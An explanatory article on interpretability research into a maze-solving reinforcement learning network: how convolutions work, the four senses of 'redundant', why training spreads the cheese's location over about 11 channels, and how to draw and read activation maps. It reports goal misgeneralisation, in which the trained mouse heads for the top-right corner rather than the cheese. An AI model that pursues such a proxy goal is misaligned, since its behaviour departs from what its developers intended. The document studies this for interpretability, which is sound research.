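# Redundant goal representations in convolutional networks: finding, checking and editing the channels that encode one variable

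## The maze network and what it means for a channel to track a variable

A convolutional neural network is a program that processes images and other data laid out on a grid. Each of its layers outputs a stack of grids of numbers. People who study a trained network often want to know which of these grids encode a particular quantity, such as the position of an object. There may be only one, or there may be ten or twenty, in which case researchers call the representation redundant. The number of grids matters to anyone who wants to read, delete or change the quantity.

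The best-studied case is a network that steers a mouse through a maze towards a piece of cheese. Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained it in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Mini, Grietzer and colleagues then looked for where the network represents the cheese's location in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023).

### From image to action

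The maze network receives a colour picture of the whole maze, 64 pixels by 64, as three grids of numbers: one each for red, green and blue. Its first layer is a convolution. A convolution slides a small window, often three cells by three, across the grids. At every position it multiplies the numbers inside the window by a fixed set of weights, called a filter, and adds up the products. The sums, laid out in the order of the positions, form a new grid, and that grid is a channel. If x_c is input channel c, then output channel k at row i and column j is

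y_k(i, j) = b_k + Σ_c Σ_(u,v) w_k,c(u, v) · x_c(i + u, j + v)

where w_k is filter k, the offsets u and v run over the window, and b_k is a constant. A layer with 128 filters outputs 128 channels. Training sets the weights, and nobody assigns a filter its job.

An activation is a single number in a channel. An activation map is a picture of one channel's activations for one input, usually coloured by sign and size.

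A filter that responds to cheese responds to it anywhere in the picture, because the same weights apply at every position. If the cheese moves left, the response moves left too, except near the edges. Each sum uses only nearby cells, so information spreads slowly across the grid. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (Turner, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), an earlier blog post about the same project, reports that at the relevant layer, cheese in the top-left corner of the picture can affect only 25 of a channel's 256 activations, and cheese in the middle can affect 100.

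The network also uses ReLUs and residual addition. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) replaces every negative number with zero: ReLU(x) = max(0, x). Without a step like this, a stack of convolutions could do no more than one large convolution. Residual addition adds a block's input back to its output, so the block computes x + F(x). In the maze network, F consists of a ReLU, a convolution, another ReLU and another convolution. After the block, each channel holds its previous values plus F's output for that channel.

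The network has three Impala blocks, named after the 2018 system that introduced the design. Each block begins with a convolution, then halves the height and width of the grids by max pooling, which keeps only the largest number in each small neighbourhood. It then applies two residual blocks with two convolutions each. Each Impala block therefore has five convolutions, and the network has 15 convolutions and 3.5 million parameters in total. After the last block, ordinary layers without grid structure turn the numbers into probabilities for the mouse's five options: up, down, left, right and stay.

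Mini and colleagues focused on the layer about halfway through the network, just after the first residual block of the second Impala block. By then pooling has reduced the grid from 64×64 to 16×16. There are 128 channels, which gives 128 × 16 × 16 = 32,768 activations. *Impoola* (2025), a study of the same architecture, gives 16, 32 and 32 filters as the base configuration for the three blocks, so the maze network has four times the usual number of channels at this depth. The maze is a grid of 25×25 squares, so no cell of a 16×16 channel corresponds to exactly one square.

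### Training, and what happens when the cheese moves

Langosco and colleagues trained the network by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to make actions that lead to reward more likely. Training ran for 200 million time steps on 100,000 randomly generated mazes. Reaching the cheese earned a reward of 10 and ended the episode. In every training maze, the cheese was in the top-right 5×5 squares. The team trained 15 such networks, with cheese regions from 1×1 to 15×15, and Mini and colleagues mostly studied the 5×5 one.

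When the cheese can be anywhere in the maze, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner instead, though in some mazes it settles well below the corner. A later study of the same network, *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* (2023), reports that the mouse very rarely gets stuck somewhere unexpected.

This is an instance of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays competent on inputs unlike those in training but pursues the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues contrast it with a failure of capability, in which the agent stops doing anything sensible. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) still uses essentially the same definition.

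The formal definition compares two explanations of a trajectory τ, the sequence of states and actions the agent went through. Let p_agt(τ) be the probability of τ averaged over agents that each pursue some reward, and p_dev(τ) its probability averaged over "devices", which map observations to actions without any goal. A policy misgeneralises its goal if it earns low reward in the new setting and yet p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ) on average. Langosco and colleagues calculated both in a small grid world. For a policy that kept walking to the goal's old position, the negative log probability was 14.1 under p_agt and 30 under p_dev (lower means more likely). For a policy that had merely memorised a route, the values were 72 and 69. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so the judgement about the maze network is based on observing the mouse's behaviour.

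The 5×5 network both heads for the corner and pursues the cheese, and the reason is unsettled. Related networks trained with the cheese in a 1×1 or 2×2 region never pursued cheese outside the top-right area. One explanation, described in the later study as a wild guess, is that training first produced a habit of going to the corner, then a pull towards the cheese, and ended before the habit had disappeared. Brown and Young's experiments make this a little more plausible. They trained maze-solving convolutional agents to seek one object and then another, and preferences from the first stage persisted after the second. But the maze network had only one stage of training, so the parallel is loose.

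Mini and colleagues could partly predict whether the mouse would go to the cheese or the top-right corner. These mazes have no loops, so a single direct route joins any two squares. The routes to the cheese and to the corner usually run together for a while and then part at what is called the decision square. A maze has no decision square if the cheese lies on the way to the corner. The team kept the 5,239 of 10,000 random mazes that had a decision square and had the cheese outside the training region. Always predicting that the mouse gets the cheese is right in 71.4% of them. A logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of features, reached 82.4% using three distances. The mouse is less likely to get the cheese as each of these distances increases.

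| Distance left out of the regression | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 82.4% |
| Cheese to top-right square, straight line | 75.9% |
| Decision square to cheese, in steps | 81.9% |
| Decision square to cheese, straight line | 81.7% |

Most of the predictive power comes from the distance between the cheese and the corner. The other two distances correlate at 0.886, so either can largely replace the other, and Mini and colleagues are more cautious about the straight-line one. Still, straight-line distances should not matter much to an agent that plans the shortest walk to a reward. Because the mouse's route varies with the location of the cheese, the network must carry information about that location somewhere between the image and the action.

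### What it means to track the cheese

Channel 55's activation map, for example, is positive where the cheese is and negative elsewhere. When only the cheese moves, the positive patch moves with it.

Mini and colleagues judged by eye that 11 of the 128 channels follow the cheese this way. Based on that count, they called the network's representation of its goal redundant.

A tracking channel is a channel whose activation map changes in a regular way with the target variable (the quantity someone is looking for, here the cheese's location), whether or not behaviour depends on the channel. The term is more modest than "motivation". When the blog post appeared, a commenter asked why the team described channel 55 as part of the network's motivation to seek cheese, when it might simply encode where the cheese is. One reply was that "motivation" is shorthand for whatever part of the computation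 draws the mouse towards a place, where that place follows the cheese. On that reading, the word describes what later layers do with channel 55, and an activation map contains no information about later layers.

Tracking is also a weaker condition than depending on the target variable alone, because a channel could track the cheese accurately and respond to the walls too. Mini and colleagues hypothesize that each of their 11 channels is a function only of the cheese's position in the image. This stronger claim needs a separate test.

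A map of channel 55's activations doesn't show whether its negative values affect later layers. The next residual block opens with a ReLU, which sets them to zero, but Turner and colleagues point out that residual addition also carries them around that block unchanged. They then reach the first convolution of the third Impala block, where their effect depends on that convolution's weights.

### Four meanings of "redundant"

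Researchers use the word for at least four different situations, and these part company as soon as someone damages or edits the network.

One sense of "redundant" is that an observer can read the same information in several channels. For example, an observer can locate the cheese from channel 55's map alone, or from the map of channel 88, another of the 11. Visual inspection can establish this kind of redundancy, and the 11 channels can be called redundant only in this sense. Bonet, Ortega and colleagues (2021), in *Channel redundancy and overlap in convolutional neural networks with channel-wise NNK graphs*, found significant overlap between channels in convolutional networks, so the maze network is not unusual. The amount of overlap varied with the depth of the layer and with regularisation (measures during training that discourage overfitting). *Frivolous Units* (2019) uses a stricter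 definition, counting units as redundant when their activations are linearly dependent. If channel C always equals 2A − B, for example, a later layer can do without C by adjusting its weights on A and B. Two channels that both light up at the cheese may not meet this definition, since the rest of their maps may differ.

Shared use is a stronger condition, because it concerns what later layers do. Suppose a filter in the next layer adds channels A and B with equal weights, and nothing else reads either of them. Swapping A and B would then change nothing downstream. If B instead fed a different filter, one that affects the mouse's moves only when the cheese is near the corner, the two activation maps could look exactly as they did before. Channels are copies if they carry the same information and later layers use them in the same way. Specialised channels carry the same variable but serve different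 purposes or come into play under different conditions.

Channels can also act as backups, where one takes over only when another is lost. Suppose channel A is 3 and channel B is 2 at some position, and a later unit computes A + ReLU(B − A), which equals the larger of the two. Its output is 3. Setting B to zero leaves the output at 3, so B appears to do nothing, but setting A to zero instead lets B through and gives 2. A unit that adds the two channels outputs 5 with both, 3 without B and 2 without A, so B contributes even when A is present. If the mouse's behaviour requires only that the unit's output exceed 1, an experimenter who deletes one channel and watches the mouse will see no change, whichever channel is deleted and whichever unit is used.

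A real network shows the same ambiguity. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) describes a small digit classifier in which removing two particular units together made it misclassify a large share of the sixes, while removing either one alone did not. This result is equally consistent with one unit backing up the other and with the network normally using both. Harmless deletion also doesn't prove redundancy of any kind, because the deleted unit may have been idle. *Frivolous Units* therefore uses a separate category, "prunable", for units that can be removed without loss, whether or not other units duplicate them.

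The last case is joint coding, in which no single channel shows the variable but several together do. Let channels A and B each take the value +1 or −1, with all four combinations equally common. The cheese is in the left half of the maze when the signs agree and in the right half when they differ. Neither channel alone gives any information about where the cheese is, but together they determine which half it is in. Information theorists call such information synergistic, and use "redundant" only for information that either source supplies by itself. The same sources can carry both kinds. *Many Perception Tasks are Highly Redundant Functions of their Input Data* (2024) split up the information that different frequency bands of small photographs carry about their content, and found a lot of both kinds and little that was unique to one band.

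"Distributed" describes joint coding better than "redundant", since losing either channel in the example destroys all the information. Mini and colleagues use both words for the maze network's goal. Someone looking through activation maps would miss channels like A and B, so the paper's count of 11 includes only channels in which the cheese's location is visible by eye. The network may also encode that location elsewhere.

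## Why training spreads one variable over many channels

A channel in the maze network has 256 cells, enough to mark the cheese's position to within about two squares. Yet Mini and colleagues found 11 channels that track the cheese. Researchers have proposed several explanations for such duplication, and simple arithmetic can check most of them. Existing experiments are harder to apply to the maze network because nearly all of them used networks that classify or reconstruct images. No published study appears to have examined how goal-tracking channels form during reinforcement learning.

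### Averaging out errors

Suppose that each of k channels gives the cheese's position s plus an error, so that channel i holds x_i = s + e_i. The errors are independent and each has variance σ². A later layer that averages the channels obtains s plus the average error, whose variance is

Var((1/k) Σ e_i) = (1/k²) · kσ² = σ²/k

With 11 channels the variance falls to 0.09σ², and the typical error to 30% of what one channel gives.

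"Noise" here means the part of a channel's activation that comes from something other than the cheese, such as a nearby wall, and so varies from maze to maze. The network itself computes the same activations every time it receives the same picture. All the channels respond to the same picture, so their errors are probably not independent. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance of the average over k channels is σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k). With ρ = 0.3, the variance is 0.65σ² for two channels and 0.36σ² for 11, and it stays above 0.3σ² however many channels are averaged.

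Averaging exact duplicates achieves nothing because they have ρ = 1, so this explanation works only for channels that all follow the cheese but make different mistakes.

### Weight decay

Training often includes weight decay, a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. Suppose a later unit must receive the cheese signal at strength 1, and its weights on the channels must sum to 1. If it uses one channel, the squared weights sum to 1² = 1. If it uses k channels equally, they sum to k · (1/k)² = 1/k, which is about 0.09 for 11 channels. For a given k, an equal split gives the smallest sum.

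Weight decay alone gives no reason to use 11 channels instead of one. The calculation above leaves out each channel's incoming weights, which weight decay normally penalizes too. If a single ReLU unit has incoming weights of length r and an outgoing weight a, doubling r doubles the unit's output, so the strength of the path through it is a · r. For a strength of 1, the penalty a² + r² is smallest when a = r = 1, where it equals 2. If k units contribute equally, each needs a strength of 1/k, and its penalty is smallest when a = r = 1/√k, where it equals 2/k. The total is again 2. Uneven splits give the same total. For example, strengths of 0.9 and 0.1 have penalties of 1.8 and 0.2.

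Weight decay favors sharing a channel among later filters over giving each filter its own. If two filters each need the signal at strength 1, the minimum penalty is 2√2 ≈ 2.83 for a shared channel, however many copies the signal is split across, and 4 for two separate channels.

The calculation assumes that a and r are equal, and training with weight decay brings this about. *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves for a two-layer ReLU network that a² − r² shrinks exponentially during training. Once this difference is close to zero, the penalty depends only on the total strength of all the units.

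But weight decay can still lead to copies indirectly. A penalty on total strength favors the few features that reduce the error most for their strength. (A unit's feature here means the direction of its incoming weights.) Xu and colleagues trained a network with 200 hidden units on just four data points. The network fitted them within about 450 epochs (passes through the data), while its units still pointed in many directions. The units' strengths then shrank until about epoch 16,000. After that the directions drew together, and by epoch 80,000 the surviving units formed a few tight groups.

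Training duplicates units because weight decay always keeps the output slightly short of its target. The remaining error turns each unit towards one of only a few directions, so many of the 200 units must end up sharing a direction.

That network took a single number as input and had no convolutions, so it shows that the mechanism is possible but not that it operated in the maze network. In experiments with other target functions, the units also settled into more directions than the target contained.

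### Many filters start out useful

The loss (the quantity that training reduces) can have the same value whether one channel does a job or several share it. In *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning*, Xu, Zhang and Zhou (2025) describe how to split a unit without changing the network's output. Both halves keep the original incoming weights, and their outgoing weights sum to the original one. If the gradient was zero in the narrower network, it is also zero in the wider one. In *Efficient and Flexible Method for Reducing Moderate-size Deep Neural Networks with Condensation*, Chen and Xu (2024) do the reverse. They merge convolutional units whose incoming weights point in the same direction, which also leaves the output unchanged.

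The number of channels depends heavily on where training starts and the path it takes. Let the output be y = Σ a_i h_i, where h_i is channel i's response and a_i its outgoing weight. The gradient for a_i is (dL/dy) · h_i. The other channels affect this gradient only through dL/dy, which shrinks as the combined output improves. Until the error is gone, training keeps adjusting the weight of every channel with a useful response, even if another channel already responds the same way.

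Suppose two channels respond equally well to the cheese and start with contributions of 0.01 and 0.02, where the task requires a total of 1. If their incoming and outgoing weights are balanced as above, each contribution grows in proportion to its size, so they end at one third and two thirds. The error is then zero, and nothing removes the smaller contribution. A filter that starts out better matched to the cheese grows faster, so the final shares may be very unequal, but several channels can easily remain.

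Xu, Zhang and Zhou give a more general version of this argument. All the units in a layer obey the same equation during training, so if that equation has fewer stable end points than the layer has units, many units will finish in the same place. Their example is a small convolutional network that classifies handwritten digits. Its 32 filters formed no groups at the start, but by the time the network classified every training image correctly, they had gathered around two opposite directions. The starting weights were extremely close to zero, which encourages such grouping. In a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, the filters formed clear groups in the last convolutional layer but much less so in the first. According to the overview, this grouping is a tendency that depends on the training settings and should not be expected to be complete everywhere.

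This explanation needs fewer assumptions about the maze network than the earlier ones. It requires only more filters than the task needs, without any noise or weight decay, and the maze network is unusually wide at this layer.

### Copies in the last layer of image classifiers

Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021) ran the most thorough test of whether wide networks contain copies, in *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*. They took a trained classifier, kept a random subset of the neurons in its last hidden layer, set the others to zero and measured the test error without retraining. They repeated this for 500 random subsets of each size. In the convolutional networks, each of these neurons is the average of one channel over the whole grid, so the experiment is close to deleting channels, though the averaging discards most information about position.

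The team compared each subset's error with that of an ensemble of 20 full networks. Beyond a critical size, the excess error fell as the inverse square root of the number of neurons, and a subset did about as well as a full network trained with the same number of neurons in its last layer. Below the critical size, the error fell faster as neurons were added, which suggests that each new neuron still added new features.

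| Task | Neurons in the layer | Critical size | Layer size ÷ critical size | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST parity (is a handwritten digit odd or even?) | 512 | about 50 | about 10 | 2 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 10 classes) | 512 | about 100 | about 5 | 12 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs, 100 classes) | 1,024 | about 200 | about 5 | 14 |

The intrinsic dimension is roughly the number of coordinates needed to describe how the layer's activations vary from image to image. It is far smaller than the number of neurons, so many neurons can carry the same information.

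Doimo and colleagues also used linear regression to predict the whole layer's activations from a subset. Around the critical size, the prediction became almost perfect. In small subsets, the residuals (the small differences between predicted and actual activations) were correlated because the subset lacked some features entirely. Above the critical size, the correlation was close to zero. Averaging helps most in this case, when the information is the same and the errors are independent.

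The match with the averaging formula is looser than it looks, because the formula gives a variance that falls as 1/k and a standard deviation that falls as 1/√k, but doesn't determine which of the two a classification error should follow. Doimo and colleagues mention earlier work by Geiger and colleagues in which the error fell as 1/k in networks trained without weight decay. The residuals are better evidence for averaging than the exponent is.

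These copies are also larger than the ones in the maze network. Each copy is a group of 50 to 200 neurons, and a single neuron cannot do the group's job. Mini and colleagues claim that single channels in the maze network each encode the cheese's location.

The copies appeared only when the network was trained with regularisation, in this case weight decay, and reached zero training error. When the team trained two convolutional designs on CIFAR-10 without weight decay, the residuals stayed correlated and the inverse-square-root pattern disappeared. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, even a ResNet50 with 8,192 neurons in its last hidden layer misclassified about 8% of its training images. It had no copies, and half of its neurons were not enough to reconstruct the rest.

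*An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (Doimo, 2025) describes when the copies form. On CIFAR-10, the residuals became less and less correlated until about epoch 160, when the full network reached zero training error. Over the next 20 epochs, random subsets of 128 and 256 neurons also reached zero training error. In this second phase, the full network's test error fell from 4.8% to 3.9%, although its training error was already zero.

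Width matters too, but widening only the last layer isn't enough. When Doimo did this to a narrow network, its test error stayed about the same. When he widened the earlier layers and held the last one at 128 neurons, copies appeared, and about 16 neurons were enough to make a copy. The same design needed about 350 when the last layer wasn't held at 128.

The need for weight decay seems to conflict with the calculation above, in which the penalty was the same for any number of copies. Both could be true if weight decay works by removing whatever else the spare neurons would carry. A neuron starts with random incoming weights, and without a penalty, the parts that don't affect the training error can stay indefinitely. With a penalty, those parts shrink, leaving mostly the few features that the data support. This explanation fits the grouping in the small ReLU network, but nobody has shown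 that it applies to Doimo and colleagues' much larger networks.

### Random subsets with a new readout

In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) found a good deal of redundancy in ImageNet networks, including a ResNet50. They picked random neurons from the layer before the output and trained a simple linear model, called a probe, to do a new classification task using only those neurons. On the ResNet50, a probe using 20% of the layer's neurons came within 5% of the CIFAR-10 accuracy of a probe using the whole layer.

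They summarise this as the share of neurons that one can discard at random while keeping a given fraction of the full accuracy. For 90% of the full accuracy, the shares are:

| Network | Neurons | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Flowers (102 classes) | Pets (37 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 512 | 80% | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 90% | 50% | 20% | 90% |
| VGG16 | 4,096 | 95% | 80% | 80% | 95% |

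The same 2,048 neurons are highly redundant for distinguishing ten kinds of object but much less redundant for distinguishing 102 kinds of flower. A layer's redundancy therefore depends on the variable. The location of one piece of cheese takes only two coordinates to describe, so a wide layer has room to represent it many times over.

Nanda and colleagues' result differs from Doimo and colleagues' largely because of the probe. Nanda and colleagues trained a new readout for every subset to measure what information an observer could extract, whereas Doimo and colleagues kept the network's own readout to measure whether the network still worked. An observer can easily extract information from a layer even when the network's own readout no longer works on it. Nanda and colleagues also accepted some loss of accuracy, which fell mainly on a few classes, so a random subset with a good average score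 may still have lost most of its information about one class.

Adversarial training, in which developers train a network on images they have altered slightly to cause mistakes, increased the redundancy. Nanda and colleagues compared random subsets of neurons using centred kernel alignment, a score from 0 to 1 for whether two sets of neurons treat the same images as similar. In the adversarially trained ResNet50, two random subsets with 10% of the neurons each scored about 0.8. In the ordinary ResNet50, the subsets needed 20% each to reach a similar score. This may be because small changes to an image disturb each neuron a little differently, which would make averaging across neurons more useful, but the experiment doesn't test this.

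Width had a large effect here as well. In a version of ResNet50 with only eight neurons in this layer, the probe needed about 90% of the layer to come close to full accuracy.

### Dropout and how to measure redundancy

Dropout is the most intuitive cause of redundancy. It sets randomly chosen units to zero at each step of training, so a network that relies on one unit often fails. Suppose dropout deletes each channel with probability p and multiplies the surviving ones by 1/(1 − p) to keep the average output the same. If the channels contribute c_1, …, c_k to an output and the contributions sum to 1, the output has variance

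(p/(1 − p)) · Σ c_i²

With p = 0.5, the variance is 1 for a single channel and 0.09 for 11 equal ones. It adds directly to a squared-error loss. Trading incoming weights against outgoing ones could reduce the weight decay penalty on a path, but it does not change the dropout penalty, since each c_i is already the product of the two. So dropout penalises reliance on one channel, at least when it deletes whole channels. Standard dropout in a convolutional layer deletes individual cells, and neighbouring cells of the same channel may make up for the deleted ones.

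The experimental results are much less clear than the formula. Xu, Zhang and Zhou report that dropout makes units gather into groups even when the starting weights are of normal size. But Doimo and colleagues' copies formed without dropout. Nanda and colleagues trained ResNet50s with dropout rates from 0.1 to 0.8, and another with a penalty on correlations between neurons. Neither dropout nor the penalty changed the redundancy much.

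Bonet and colleagues found the opposite effect in a small CIFAR-10 classifier with six convolutional layers of 16 channels each. They used each channel's activations alone to identify a given image's close neighbours. Two channels overlap to the extent that they share neighbours. Higher dropout rates led to less overlap in the intermediate layers. Overlap also fell with depth, whereas the ResNet-18 showed more grouping in its last layer than in its first, so depth is a poor guide to redundancy. In the small classifier's last layer, a few channels accounted for most of the overlap, and others were almost independent. This resembles the maze network, where a minority of channels track the cheese's position.

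Part of the disagreement comes from the word "redundancy", since these studies measure different things. Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Shannon observables*, separate two of them. Both use mutual information, I(X; Y), which is the amount by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. Let X_1, …, X_n be the channels, X all of them together, X_−i all of them except channel i, and Y the target variable. The average degrees of redundancy and vulnerability are

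r̄ = Σ I(X_i; Y) / I(X; Y)

v̄ = Σ I(X_i; Y | X_−i) / I(X; Y)

Roughly, r̄ is the number of channels that can each supply a typical piece of the information on their own, and v̄ is the number of channels whose individual loss would destroy it. If three channels each give the complete answer, r̄ = 3 and v̄ = 0. For the two channels whose signs had to be compared to locate the cheese, r̄ = 0 and v̄ = 2. Both values are zero when any two of three channels together give the answer but no single one does. Such a layer would keep the information after losing any one channel.

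Gutknecht and colleagues used these measures on a small digit classifier with three layers of five neurons. In some versions, they applied dropout, silencing one random neuron of a chosen layer at every training step. This cut that layer's vulnerability about a hundredfold and left the network's accuracy essentially unchanged. Redundancy rose only moderately, and only in the first layer. Deleting a neuron after training lowered accuracy by less than 0.3 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8 to 16.9 points in networks trained without dropout. Dropout therefore made the layers far more tolerant of damage without making each neuron much more informative by itself. It might have a similar effect in a maze-solving network, and visual inspection would then miss most of the change.

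However, a deletion can do harm even when vulnerability is low. The remaining neurons still contain the information, but the later layers have fixed weights and may not be able to use it. In the ordinary networks, a neuron's contribution to vulnerability had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the accuracy lost when the researchers deleted that neuron, so it is a useful but rough predictor of the damage.

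The same team also analysed a convolutional autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. Vulnerability was practically zero in every convolutional layer. But they treated each of up to 2,048 activations as a separate source, so redundancy between two neighbouring cells in one channel counted the same as redundancy between two channels. To study the maze network's channels, one would use whole channels as the sources and the cheese's location as Y. If 11 channels each fully specified the location and the other 117 carried no information about it, r̄ would be 11 and v̄ would be 0.

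Bi, Zhu and Calhoun (2025), in *Redundancy as a Structural Information Principle for Learning and Generalization*, define redundancy as the distance between the joint distribution of the units and the distribution they would have if they were independent. For two normally distributed channels with correlation ρ, one version of this distance is −½ log(1 − ρ²). They argue that networks generalise best at an intermediate level of redundancy, and their experiments with image autoencoders support this. The measure is too broad for the maze network because it doesn't involve a target variable, so two channels that both respond to walls would score as highly as two that both track the cheese.

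### What carries over to goal channels

Mini and colleagues studied the maze network only after training, so we don't know when the 11 channels began to encode the cheese's position, or whether they all began at the same time. The results from classifiers apply only partly to this network. For example, zero training error has no exact counterpart in reinforcement learning, where there are no correct answers to match. The closest equivalent would be a mouse that reaches the cheese in every training maze.

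The training mazes also differ from ordinary image data in that the cheese was always in the top-right region. This probably matters, because every useful gradient for detecting the cheese came from there. Whatever duplicated the cheese channels therefore acted on a very narrow range of locations, which was not true in any of the classifier experiments.

Most plausibly, many of the 128 filters responded somewhat to the cheese at the start, training strengthened several of them, and nothing later removed the extra channels. Averaging may have made the extra channels useful. This explanation applies to channels that do the same job, and would need revising if the channels turn out to serve different conditions.

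Researchers could test these explanations by training maze networks with 32, 64 and 128 channels at this layer, with and without weight decay, and saving copies of each network during training. If many filters start out useful, the tracking channels should appear early and at about the same time, and wider networks should have more of them. If weight decay is responsible, the filters should become similar late, after the mouse reliably reaches the cheese, and should stay dissimilar in networks trained without weight decay. If averaging matters, the channels' errors should be only weakly correlated across mazes, and reading several channels together should locate the cheese more accurately than reading the best single channel.

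## Making activation maps and picking out the channels that track the goal

Any study of redundant channels starts with a list of them. At the layer Mini and colleagues studied, the network produces 128 activation maps for each maze, which one person can look through in minutes. It takes more thought to choose the mazes and decide what counts as tracking the goal.

### The discovery of channel 55

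Mini and colleagues narrowed the field before they looked at individual channels. For an experiment in steering the mouse, they had already computed the difference between the activations with and without cheese:

D = Activ(m, c, s) − Activ(m, ∅, s)

Here Activ stands for all the activations at the layer, m for the maze's layout, c for the cheese's position, ∅ for the absence of cheese, and s for the mouse's starting square in the bottom-left corner. D has one 16×16 grid per channel. If a channel's grid contains only zeros, the cheese has no effect on that channel in that maze.

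Peli Grietzer looked through the channels that the cheese affected and found channel 55. Its values are usually about 0.6 at the cheese and about −0.2 elsewhere. Ulisse Mini had built a maze editor, and Alex Turner had built a display of the activations that updated with every edit. With these tools, the team watched channel 55's positive patch move with the cheese and found ten more channels that did the same, for a total of 11: 7, 8, 42, 44, 55, 77, 82, 88, 89, 99 and 113.

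These numbers apply to one layer only. The network's last convolutional layer also has a channel 7, but a different filter computes it.

An editor with live maps helps you find a channel like 55 quickly, but it is unreliable for counting such channels, and a slower procedure leaves a better record. The person moving the cheese knows where the patch should appear and can stop as soon as a channel looks convincing. Mini and colleagues describe their selection only as visual inspection. They print maps of all 11 channels with the cheese in different places, so readers can check those, but they don't list which of the other 117 channels came close to being selected.

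### Choosing a layer

Mapping the goal's location requires a layer that still has a spatial grid. In the maze network, the grid measures 32×32 after the first Impala block, 16×16 after the second and 8×8 after the third, so each cell is about 0.8, 1.6 or 3.1 maze squares wide. Early maps are sharper, but each cell depends on only a few pixels, and an early channel that marks the cheese may simply respond to yellow. By the later layers, the network has had more steps to turn the goal's location into a choice of move.

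*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis from the University of Cape Town, gives numbers for a related network with five convolutional layers. Its agent plays Heist, a maze game in which the player collects up to three coloured keys in a fixed order and then a gem. The author trained probes to identify which object the agent had to collect next and which way it would move.

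| Layer | Next object | Direction of move |
|---|---|---|
| First probed convolution | 20.0% | 25.1% |
| Second | 96.6% | 42.7% |
| Third | 99.3% | 63.6% |
| Fourth | 97.6% | 51.7% |
| First layer without a grid | 87.5% | 62.9% |
| Second layer without a grid | 76.8% | 67.3% |
| Third layer without a grid | 20.4% | 21.1% |

Information about the goal is easiest to read in the middle of this network, and Mini and colleagues also looked in the middle of theirs. But the low score for the first convolution is misleading, because five of its channels individually identified the blue key with more than 90% accuracy, even though a probe on the whole layer did no better than guessing. It is therefore worth drawing maps for the layers on either side of the chosen one too.

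### Building two sets of mazes

The mazes in the first set have the same walls, colours and mouse position, and differ only in the position of the cheese. Any change in the channel's map must therefore be caused by the cheese.

Moving the cheese is a better test than deleting it, because training never included mazes without cheese: each episode ended when the mouse reached it. The difference D is still useful for discarding channels that don't respond to the cheese at all. But a channel can have a large value in D without tracking the cheese's position, for example if its activations drop across a whole region whenever cheese is present.

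The new cheese positions should be far apart, and most of them should lie outside the top-right region where the cheese appeared during training. Otherwise, a channel that always activates near the top-right corner will seem to track the cheese. The mouse should also be far from the cheese, because when the two are close together, a channel that tracks the mouse looks the same as one that tracks the cheese.

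The second set instead keeps the cheese at one place in the image and varies the walls, the mouse's position, and the maze's size and colours. If a channel depends only on the cheese's location, its map should hardly change.

The same maze square can appear at different places in the image, because mazes range from 3×3 to 25×25 squares and a border of wall fills the rest of the picture around the smaller ones. For example, the top-left square of a 15×15 maze is not in the same place as the top-left square of a 25×25 maze. The generator also fixes some squares. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* notes that, if rows and columns count from zero, squares with two even coordinates are always corridor and squares with two odd coordinates are always wall. Selecting among ordinary mazes therefore cannot separate the cheese from this pattern.

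The same post describes a way to rank channels when a layer has too many to inspect. It measured how much each activation differed between two nearly identical mazes, and suggested comparing this with the activation's standard deviation over many random mazes, because channels work on different scales. A change of 5 is unremarkable in channel 7 of the last convolutional layer, which ranges from about 20 to 55, but would stand out in a channel that usually stays near zero.

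### Drawing the maps

Each map needs a diverging colour scale, with a neutral colour at zero, one colour for positive values and another for negative ones. The scale's limits should be the same for all maps. Many plotting programs fit the colour scale to each picture's range of values, which makes a channel with values around 0.01 look as vivid as one with values around 10 and hides changes in strength from one maze to the next.

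Those changes can carry the information. The Heist study showed the network a T-shaped maze and swapped the object at the end of one arm between a blue key, a green key, a red key and the gem. The same channels were active for all four objects, at different levels. As the agent walked through the maze, the average activations for the four objects rose and fell together, with correlations of 0.956 in one layer and 0.931 in the next. If the colour scale had been fitted to each map separately, the four maps could easily have looked identical.

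When all the channels in a layer share one colour scale, a few channels with large values can make the others look blank. A reasonable compromise is to set the scale's limits so that about 1% of activations exceed them, and to give those activations the strongest colour. Channels that still look blank can be redrawn with their own limits, as long as those limits stay the same across mazes and appear next to the map.

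Activation maps also need a colour key. Mini and colleagues drew positive values in blue and negative values in red in the blog post, but drew positive values in red in the paper. Someone who compares the two without checking the colours could wrongly conclude that channel 55 is negative at the cheese.

### Lining up the grids

To judge whether a patch is on the cheese, one needs to know which cell of the channel corresponds to the cheese's square. Mini and colleagues map the 16×16 grid linearly onto the 25×25 maze. If s is the row of the cheese in the full 25×25 picture, counting from zero, then the row of the cell is

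r = ⌊16(s + ½)/25⌋

where the half picks out the middle of the square and the brackets mean rounding down. Columns work the same way. Suppose the cheese is in row 4 of a 15×15 maze. The border adds five rows above it, so s = 9 and r = ⌊6.08⌋ = 6. Without the border, the formula would give r = 2, four cells too high. It's also worth checking which way the rows run. Mini and colleagues measure the cheese's coordinates from the bottom-left corner, while image arrays usually count rows from the top.

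Even with the right formula, a channel's activation may be consistently offset to one side of the object. Training doesn't require the two to line up exactly, because the next layer's filters can shift the activation back. In the maze network, cheese in the middle of the picture affects a 10×10 block of cells, so a channel could in principle respond to it four or five cells away.

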